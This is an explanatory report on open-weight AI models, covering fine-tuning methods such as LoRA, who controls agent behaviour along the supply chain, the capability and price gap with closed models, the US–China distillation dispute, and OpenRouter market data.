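# How open-weight releases and user fine-tuning shape AI market structure and control over agent behaviour

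## What is an open-weight model, and who shapes an agent built on one?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by large tables of weights in layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the predictions are good. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone with the weights file and the modest amount of code needed to run it has a copy of the model.

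The files can be very large. In October 2026 the French company Mistral put the weights of its trillion-parameter model, Mistral Large 4, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up two terabytes. Running the model takes a server full of specialised chips, while a model with eight billion parameters fits on one good graphics card.

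### Downloading a model and renting one

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's own or licensed services, while the developer keeps control of the weights. Software usually reaches it through an API (application programming interface). A customer's program sends text over the internet, the developer's machines send text back, and the customer pays by the token.

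Renting a model is convenient, but the developer decides how long it stays available. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. It will remove GPT-5 from its API on December 11, 2026. Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further on their own data) will lose their versions on January 14, 2027, because a fine-tuned version shuts down with its base model. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and its remaining active customers can't start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Businesses can still fine-tune some other closed models, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, through cloud services, according to Tessl (2026), a software company.

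Nobody can retire a downloaded copy in this way. But its holder has to supply the chips, security and maintenance, so many customers instead rent the open-weight model from a host, a company that runs it on its own servers and sells access. The model's developer may also be a host. Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of its Qwen models and also charges for running them in its cloud (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*). Customers who rent still depend on a supplier, but they can move the same model to another host or run it themselves.

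This choice would matter little if open-weight models were poor, but on December 3, 2026 the best of them was only 93 days behind the closed frontier by the count of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

### Open weights and open source

People often call these models "open source", but most are not. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI. Under it, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, but they must still describe where the data came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered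 them.

Hardly any prominent developer does this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe. The analyst firm RedMonk reports a similar result in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026). Of the 40 models it surveyed that were not closed, half had a recognised open-source licence on the weights, half had restrictions on use, and none qualified as open source AI. RedMonk names two research models, OLMo and Pythia, as complete releases, but judges them uncompetitive with the models in its sample. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

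RedMonk applied a scale that the G7's digital ministers (2026) had just proposed. Its lowest tier, "weights available", covers models whose licences restrict commercial use, certain countries or certain purposes. The higher tiers are, in ascending order, "open weights", "open source" and "open source with open data". Models in the bottom two tiers are open-weight in the ordinary sense, since outsiders can download and retrain them, though a licence may forbid some uses.

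People disagree about whether an open model's developer must also release the training data. Purists insist on it because nobody can rebuild a model independently without the data. Pragmatists answer that licensing training data is complicated and that the datasets are impractically large. The weights matter most for competition and control, because they are enough to run a model and to change it. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), the original developer's decisions become the defaults for everyone downstream. Without the training data, a company can train a habit out of a model but can't look up where the habit came from.

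### Ways of customising a model

The simplest method is to write a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It might include a company's name, its rules and the tone it wants. With retrieval, a search program also finds relevant passages in the company's documents and adds them alongside the user's question. Neither method changes the weights, and both work equally well with closed models.

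Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights or adds small trained parts to them. (Xu and colleagues also use the word for prompting, retrieval and building agents.) In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects example requests, each paired with the answer the model should give. The training program calculates the probability the model assigns to each successive token of that answer, then adjusts the weights to raise that probability. A few thousand good examples can be enough to teach a format or style.

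Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task, so it needs no example answers. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or a program that checks a sum. This method suits tasks where a good result is easier to recognise than to write out.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, using a single machine with eight graphics processors. Distillation needs only the text a model produces, so developers can also distil closed models, whether or not the terms of service allow it.

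### The arithmetic of low-rank fine-tuning

Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, largely because it takes so much memory. For each weight, the computer also has to store which direction to adjust it and some running averages, often at higher precision than the weight itself. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which avoids most of this extra storage.

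A table of weights, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 parameters. LoRA freezes all of them and learns a correction by multiplying two thin tables, B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the program can add the two. B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the original. The number 16 is the rank, and it limits the correction to 16 independent directions. Full retraining could use all 4,096, but Hu and colleagues hypothesized that useful changes rarely need more than a few. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

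An adapter of rank r for a square table of width d has 2r/d times as many parameters as the table, so at a given rank the share shrinks as models grow. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved for each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would therefore take about 354 gigabytes, for one shared base and a hundred adapters, instead of 35 terabytes.

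The amount of computing falls much less. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) counts 3N² multiplications per token for full fine-tuning of a table of width N, and 2N² + 6Nr for LoRA. In the example above, LoRA reduces the count from 50.3 million to 33.9 million, or by about a third. The larger benefit is that a model can now be trained on a machine only slightly bigger than the one needed to run it.

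Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models. On small and medium datasets, adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning, provided that they covered all the layers. They fell behind when a dataset held more information than they could store. In reinforcement learning, even rank-1 adapters kept up. The company offers the plausible explanation that each attempt yields roughly one bit of information, namely whether it was good or bad. At that rate, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an eight-billion-parameter Llama has three million parameters.

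In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took this to an extreme. By training just 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, they brought an eight-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on a test of school arithmetic problems. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. The result probably overstates the method's power somewhat, because Qwen's original training included data that help with mathematics, and the 13 numbers may be bringing out a skill that was already there. Thinking Machines Lab had avoided Qwen for its own main arithmetic experiments for this reason. Models with equal scores can also differ internally. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning change the weights in structurally different ways.

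Fine-tuning now costs little. Thinking Machines Lab sells it as a service, and by July 2026 it charged $0.44 per million tokens to train an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, according to Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*. At that price, a company would pay about $13 to train on 10,000 support conversations of 1,000 tokens each, three times over. The same service lets anyone fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* announcement. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. OpenAI charges $100 per hour of such training on its closed model o4-mini, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*.

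These costs don't include collecting good examples, testing the result or running the finished model. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 18% named the difficulty of fine-tuning. Still, the price of the training run no longer stops many people from fine-tuning a model. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen alone. A derivative is a model made by modifying another model's weights.

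### From original developer to user

An agent is a model connected to tools and instructions so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Several parties usually shape an agent. The original developer trains the base model, a fine-tuner trains it further, a host runs it, a deployer puts the agent to work for its staff or customers, and a user talks to it. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, treats openness as a relation between firms in such a chain. This view is useful because releasing weights changes who depends on whom.

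Fin, the company formerly named Intercom, for example, sells an agent that answers customers' questions. Salesforce bought the company in September 2026, when Fin had more than 30,000 business customers (Salesforce, 2026). According to Doyle's *AI model training and fine-tuning*, Fin's models start from open-weight models, and the company trains and hosts them on servers it rents from Amazon. Fin is therefore both the fine-tuner and the host. Suppose a shoe retailer deploys the agent and a shopper asks for a refund.

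| Part of the agent | Who fixes it | What it settles for the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) | Original developer | Which languages the agent handles, and how well it grasps a muddled complaint |
| Safety training (training to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended) | Original developer | Whether it would help someone forge a receipt |
| Fine-tuning | Fin | Whether it asks for clarification or guesses |
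| System prompt and policies | Retailer | Refunds within 30 days, and a friendly tone |
| Tools and documents | Retailer, within what Fin supports | Whether it can pay the money back or only explain the rule |
| Filters and routing | Fin trains them, the retailer writes the guidelines | Whether a human employee takes over |

The filter in the last row is a separate program that screens what goes into a model or comes out of it. Fin runs nine models side by side. One of them, the escalation router, decides whether a conversation should continue or go to a person, citing the retailer's guidelines. The company reports that the router is right more than 98% of the time.

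One row can also affect another. Fin's training comes after the original developer's safety training and can weaken it, even if nobody at Fin intends that. The retailer would have difficulty finding out whether this has happened. It cannot choose which model it gets, and when Fin launched an earlier version of its main model, it refused to tell VentureBeat which open-weight model it had built on. Users also influence the model, because Fin trains on past conversations after removing identifying details, unless the retailer opts out or belongs to a group that Fin excludes.

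Other chains are shorter. A bank that downloads a model, trains it further and runs it for its own staff is the fine-tuner, host and deployer. With a closed model, the original developer is often also the host and sees every request.

### Control over behaviour

Control over behaviour means being able to set, check, correct and stop what an agent does. The retailer sets the refund limit, checks the agent by reading transcripts or posing as a shopper, corrects it by rewriting a policy, and can switch it off. But the retailer can't change the model's weights. If the agent keeps misreading one kind of complaint whatever the policy says, only Fin can retrain it.

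The original developer shaped the agent's behaviour more than anyone else, through pretraining and safety training, but it cannot read the transcripts, fix the copies that others have downloaded or shut them down. If the retailer's agent ran on a closed model through the developer's own API, the developer could do all three, within its contracts and privacy rules.

Intercom argued to VentureBeat that pretraining is "kind of a commodity now" and that the hard part is the training a company does afterwards with its own data. If that is right, developers who pay for pretraining may struggle to earn a return, since anyone is allowed to copy and adapt the result. It is also unclear whether the market would then spread across many firms or concentrate around a few base models, hosts and fine-tuners. When thousands of companies and individuals retrain the same weights, it may be that no one firmly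 controls how the resulting agents behave, or that the deployers closest to the work gain more control than the original developer gave up.

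## How close are open-weight models to the best closed ones, and how much cheaper?

Open-weight models match the test scores of the best closed models two to ten months later, depending on the tests used. They are usually cheaper too, though the saving is often smaller than the difference in price per token.

### Measuring the lag

Raschka measured the lag with the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons across years. For each major open-weight model, the lag at launch is the number of days between a publicly available closed model first scoring as high and the release of the open weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, 2026. The lag then grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, so by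 December 3 it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind that day. Among earlier flagships, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek R1 was 130.

The count depends on the starting date. Moonshot had sold access to K3.1 Pro since October 23, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), and counting from that day would give 52 days. The choice of tests matters more. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 points on another Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But the model came only 13th in Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' long agent sessions turn out, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

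The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On its index, that lag is 8 points, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are fairly uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 (range 148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2 (range 155 to 166).

Public tests probably make open-weight models look closer to the best closed models than they are. Across 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in the first half of 2026, open-weight models lagged by four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. The lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same. The most likely explanation for the difference is that developers train, intentionally or not, on published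 questions or very similar tasks. Testing methods may also account for part of it, because some testers keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosts, where a faulty set-up can lower the score.

On those 17 benchmarks the lag was shortest around January 2025 and had grown since. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found what looks like the opposite. They divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the OpenAI model that began the era of reasoning models. In the era of agents, Moonshot took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. The time roughly halved with each era, although that trend rests on only three eras. Both findings can be true, because closed developers kept improving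 their models while open-weight developers caught up with the first one of each era. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their own tests.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much more the better model can do. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For closed models that length had been doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead meant they could complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If progress speeds up, the same lag will mean a larger difference in ability.

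All these figures compare models that the public can use, and the leading labs have stronger ones. Anthropic, for example, does not offer its Mythos 5 model to the general public. Released models may also have existed for months before they came out. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Fable 5, assuming the underlying model was ready by mid-February. Adding 114 days to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag would more than double it.

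### Price per token and per task

Model developers quote prices per million tokens, and charge more for the text the model writes than for the text a customer sends. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compared Kimi K3 with its rivals of July 2026. The table shows each model's token prices, its speed, and the cost of running it on every test in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

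| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Full test run | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
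| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

Kimi K3's tokens cost 30% as much as Fable 5's, but its full test run cost 43% as much. K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its run cost 71% as much. The savings on the full run are smaller because K3 generates many tokens before it reaches an answer. It produced about 130 million output tokens over the tests, while the median model produced about 63 million. At $15 per million, those tokens account for roughly $1,950 of the run's $2,437 cost.

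The cost of the test run is still an imperfect guide to the cost of finished work, because it leaves out the cost of running an agent again or doing the job by hand when it fails. Accounting for failures would change this comparison only slightly, because K3 scored just two points below Fable 5 on the index. K3 was also the slowest of the six, which matters if a customer is waiting for a reply.

Whether a model is open-weight is a poor guide to its price. Grok 4.5, a closed model, was the cheapest to test, and K3 cost 3.8 times as much. Moonshot later priced K3.1 Pro a third lower than K3, at $2 for input and $10 for output. According to Willison, that was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol, another closed model. A version two to three times as fast costs double.

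### Running the weights oneself

Anyone may download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few can run it. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressing them to four bits each reduces that to 1.4 terabytes, with some loss of precision. Even then, the weights alone would fill most of the memory in a server with eight 192-gigabyte data-centre chips.

问舟 reports that the model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token. This design, called mixture of experts, sends each token through a small part of the network. It saves much computation but little memory, because the next token may need a different part, so the chips must keep the whole network in memory.

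Users with less hardware have to accept a weaker model. By Mozilla's count in September 2026, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of Artificial Analysis's index, and the best one for a single graphics card scored 23 points below. The lag of two to six months at launch therefore applies to models that most users will rent from a host, and the lag is longer for models that run on a desktop computer.

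Renting is often cheaper as well, because a server costs about as much idle as busy and a host can spread that cost over many customers. Buying a server makes most sense for an organisation that has heavy, steady use or can't send its data outside. Even developers run short of machines. According to Taboga, Moonshot paused new subscriptions days after releasing K3 because it couldn't serve everyone.

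### The long fall in prices, and some exceptions

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen fast. Mozilla tracked the price of the cheapest model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, and found that it fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. One reason is that smaller models can now do what only large ones could before. Cloutier and colleagues note that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 came close to GPT-4o with less than a fifth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B.

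Open weights also limit what any one seller can charge. Taboga points out that if several hosts can run the same model, the price can't stay far above the cost of renting the chips. The developer of a closed model decides what to charge for it.

But the prices of particular models can rise. On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Mozilla calls this the first list-price rise for an open model. A chip shortage is one plausible reason, given Moonshot's trouble a few weeks earlier. Other hosts of DeepSeek's models don't have to raise their prices, but they may if they face the same shortage.

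Open-weight developers have also begun to charge more for their best models. In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, a 27-fold difference. By July 2026 Kimi K3's output cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Taboga describes K3 as near the frontier in both capability and price. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, open models were on average nearly 90% cheaper than closed ones in mid-2025, but that average includes models of every size and quality, so it can hide rising prices for the best open models.

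### Why the lag is short

Repeating a discovery is easier than making one, because a developer that sees a rival's new model knows that the approach works and can skip many of the failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that most notable innovations have come from the organisations with the most computing power, and that the others keep up mainly by replicating them. Epoch AI's estimates suggest how much computing power this can save. Training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and GPT-5 took perhaps eleven times as many, though Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Yet K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it.

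Some developers make replication even easier by publishing their methods. Nvidia releases training data and recipes for some of its Nemotron models. Competition also helps because it pushes closed developers to sell each advance quickly, and others can study it once it is on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, compared with every 213 days in the first era that Cloutier and colleagues studied.

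A follower can also distil the leader's models, and in 2026 governments began to argue over this practice.

### The dispute over distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, it made a similar accusation against Alibaba over 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

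The US government took up the complaint. In July, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow (2026), *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million for leaving out the cost of distilled data. The figure never included earlier research and experiments either.

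When Moonshot released K3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By September 30, OpenAI was alleging wide-scale distillation by Moonshot, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

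China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation about K3 and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to a summary that accompanies CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In response to the September advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate and notes that labs routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. The disagreement is about permission, fake accounts and whether the alleged campaigns took place. Taboga writes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that data from such campaigns went into K3.

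The evidence that Chinese developers queried Claude on a large scale is fairly detailed, although much of it comes from a competitor. There is little evidence of how much they gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. The number of exchanges isn't much help in estimating the gain. If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges held 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would total 115 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 18 trillion that Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen2.5. But a small amount of the right data can improve a model a lot late in training, as the Qwen model trained on 1,000 of DeepSeek R1's solutions suggests. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figure for those gains.

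Taboga gives two reasons to think that copying works less well than it seems to. The first is that mistakes compound over a long task. If a student model has a probability ε of departing from what its teacher would have done at each step, the chance of at least one departure over T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. When ε is 1%, that is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. After a departure, the student is in a situation that the teacher's examples never covered, and it hasn't learned how to recover. Reinforcement learning teaches recovery, because the model trains on the situations it gets itself into. The second reason is that closed developers now hide or summarise their models' step-by-step reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy.

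Both reasons are weaker than they first look. A developer can distil first and use reinforcement learning afterwards, and Moonshot used a great deal of reinforcement learning to turn K3 into K3.1 Pro. Anthropic reports that some companies also used Claude to grade their models' answers and to build training tasks. Neither use is imitation. In the same report, Anthropic says that several of them extracted some of the hidden reasoning.

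The specific charge that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Fable 5 looks weaker than the general one. Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before K3. Anthropic's September report describes campaigns mainly against its older Opus models, and mentions a single distillation case involving Fable or anything stronger. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers complained in July about the lack of evidence. After K3 beat both GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 on the coding leaderboard run by the model-ranking company Arena, its head, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese labs advance only by distilling American models. However, Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who attributes China's rapid progress partly to theft through distillation.

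Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers. A developer can therefore distil from them without sending a request to Claude or GPT, which may make it harder to tell who copied whom.

Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as closed developers get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If distillation is the core of how Chinese developers build models, better defences should lengthen the lag. Anthropic strengthened its defences with Fable 5 in June and again with Fable 5.1 in September, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still arrived only 64 days behind. This is only mild evidence against the agencies' view, since Moonshot built the model on K3 and could have used exchanges it had collected earlier.

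## Do open-weight models take business from closed developers?

By August 2026, open-weight models held most of the top places on OpenRouter, the marketplace that provides much of the public evidence on what AI customers buy. But their tokens are cheap, and in 2025 open-weight models accounted for only about 4% of customer spending there. Closed developers show little sign of losing revenue overall. Open-weight models may be limiting what closed developers can charge for their cheaper models, though the evidence is thin.

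### Cheap, nearly as good and little used

OpenRouter gives customers a single connection to hundreds of open and closed models. It passes on each host's price and adds a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit. Customers can easily switch models there, so open-weight models should have done well if people chose by price and test scores.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that open-weight models earned little on OpenRouter. From May to September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the platform's tokens and earned about 96% of its revenue, estimated by multiplying tokens by prices. Customers favoured closed models even though they cost about six times as much per token and open-weight models averaged 90% of their score on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. In one week of September, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models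 and $76,000 on those of DeepSeek, the highest-earning open-weight developer.

Some closed models looked like poor value. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 235B outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 0.75 to 0.67 on GPQA and by 0.52 to 0.46 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Nagle and Yue also ran regressions to compare models with similar prices and scores, and estimated that open-weight models received 63% to 88% fewer tokens than closed ones. When they let the effect of test scores differ between open and closed models, the estimates stayed large but were no longer statistically significant.

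### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue simulated how much customers would save by switching from closed to open-weight models. For each closed model in each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open-weight model with a higher benchmark score and a lower price. If they found one, they moved all the closed model's tokens to it and counted the difference in price as a saving. When several models qualified, they tested three ways of choosing between them: the highest-scoring, the cheapest and the best value. They repeated the simulation with four benchmarks. Total simulated spending fell by 57.4% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%.

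Nagle and Yue then applied that percentage, 70.6%, to the whole market for renting models through an API. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, had estimated spending in the first half of 2025 from a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies. Nagle and Yue extrapolated this to $35.1 billion for the full year, which gave possible savings of $24.8 billion. Using two other estimates of the market's size, one from Google's token counts and one from OpenAI's revenue, they calculated possible savings of up to $48.3 billion.

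The market size is a weak point in Nagle and Yue's estimate of forgone savings. They put spending in the first half of the year at $8.6 billion, so their annual total requires spending to triple to $26.5 billion in the second half. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) cites Menlo Ventures figures of $3.5 billion in early 2025 and $8.4 billion about six months later. These appear to be annual rates. If so, and if growth continued at the same pace, customers spent about $9.5 billion over the year, and the forgone savings would be closer to $6.7 billion.

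The 70.6% figure also assumes that benchmark scores measure what customers want. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent tokens on OpenRouter, according to Demirer and colleagues. But LiveCodeBench consists of puzzles from programming contests, and a model can be good at those and still be worse at repairing a company's existing software. Much of the use that the simulation moves to other models belonged to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, at a time when programmers on OpenRouter strongly preferred Anthropic's models. It seems more likely that those programmers had noticed something the benchmarks missed than that they were all overpaying.

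The simulation also assumes that the replacement model would use the same number of tokens. Some open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, use many more tokens to finish a task, which would reduce the saving.

Nagle and Yue describe the $24.8 billion as the value that customers implicitly place on everything that prices and scores don't measure. A company may have spent months adapting its prompts to one model, or may want a large supplier it can hold to a contract. Other customers may be mistaken. Nagle and Yue have met people who think that a Chinese model sends their data to China even when it runs on their own machines. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, compares the situation to the 1990s, when "no one ever got fired for buying Microsoft". (Nagle is the advising chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.) Nagle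 and Yue's study can't separate good reasons from mistakes, so it doesn't show how much of the $24.8 billion customers could save.

Some of the saving doesn't require open weights, because customers using an outdated closed model could often save money by switching to a newer closed one. Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open-weight models disappeared and their users had to move to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, those users would together pay $350 million to $1.23 billion more. The increase would be small because few people used open-weight models and closed developers also sell cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite series.

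### How customers respond to prices

Demirer and colleagues studied OpenRouter data for all of 2025 and added data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Across 152 models, they estimated that an open-weight model cost about 87% less than a closed one with the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. They round this saving to 90%. A revised version of the paper by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, which the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published in 2026, also gives a figure of about 90%.

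Many customers changed models several times in 2025, but they mostly moved from one closed model to another. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of tokens at some point that year, and none of the ten most-used models in December had been released by February. Inertia therefore can't fully explain the weak demand for open-weight models.

Economists measure how strongly customers respond to price using elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity sold for each 1% change in price. Suppose a host sells 100 million tokens a day at $1 per million, for daily revenue of $100, and then cuts its price by 10%.

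| Elasticity | Tokens sold after the cut | Revenue after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 105 million | $95 |
| −1.11 | 112 million | $101 |
| −3 | 137 million | $123 |

A price cut loses revenue when elasticity is weaker than −1, because the extra sales don't make up for the lower price, and raises revenue when it is stronger.

Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of −1.11 by comparing hosts of the same open-weight model on the same day, because their prices varied while quality stayed the same. Some of the response may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, since it can choose a host automatically and takes price into account. A host that cuts its price mainly takes business from other hosts, so demand for AI as a whole must respond less than this estimate suggests. A price cut across the whole market would therefore probably reduce total spending in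 the short run. Over several years the effect could be different, because companies find new uses for cheap tokens.

The figure also doesn't show whether cheap open-weight models attract customers from closed ones. Lisk (2026) studied this directly in a student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, using 27 weeks of data up to February 2026. Lisk estimated that a 10% rise in one product's price would increase use of a typical product in the same group (open or closed) by about 1.3%, and use of a typical product in the other group by less than 0.1%. On these estimates, DeepSeek competes mainly with Qwen, and Claude with Gemini.

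This is suggestive, but the estimates are fragile. The prices of individual models hardly changed, so Lisk had to combine 53 models into 20 products by developer and tier (flagship, mid-range or budget). Lisk also had to assume the size of the market outside OpenRouter, and the calculation broke down when that assumed market was twice as large. Since most open-weight models were cheap, the results may partly reflect a divide between cheap and expensive models.

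A discount by OpenAI was closer to an experiment. From July 27 to August 14, 2026, the company offered OpenRouter's customers half off two new models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. It also cut its list prices on July 30, so for most of that time Luna cost 90% less than at launch and Terra 60% less. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Luna rose to 13.8 times its earlier level and use of Terra to 5.6 times. At those prices, spending rose by roughly 38% on Luna and 124% on Terra, implying price elasticities of about −1.1 and −1.9.

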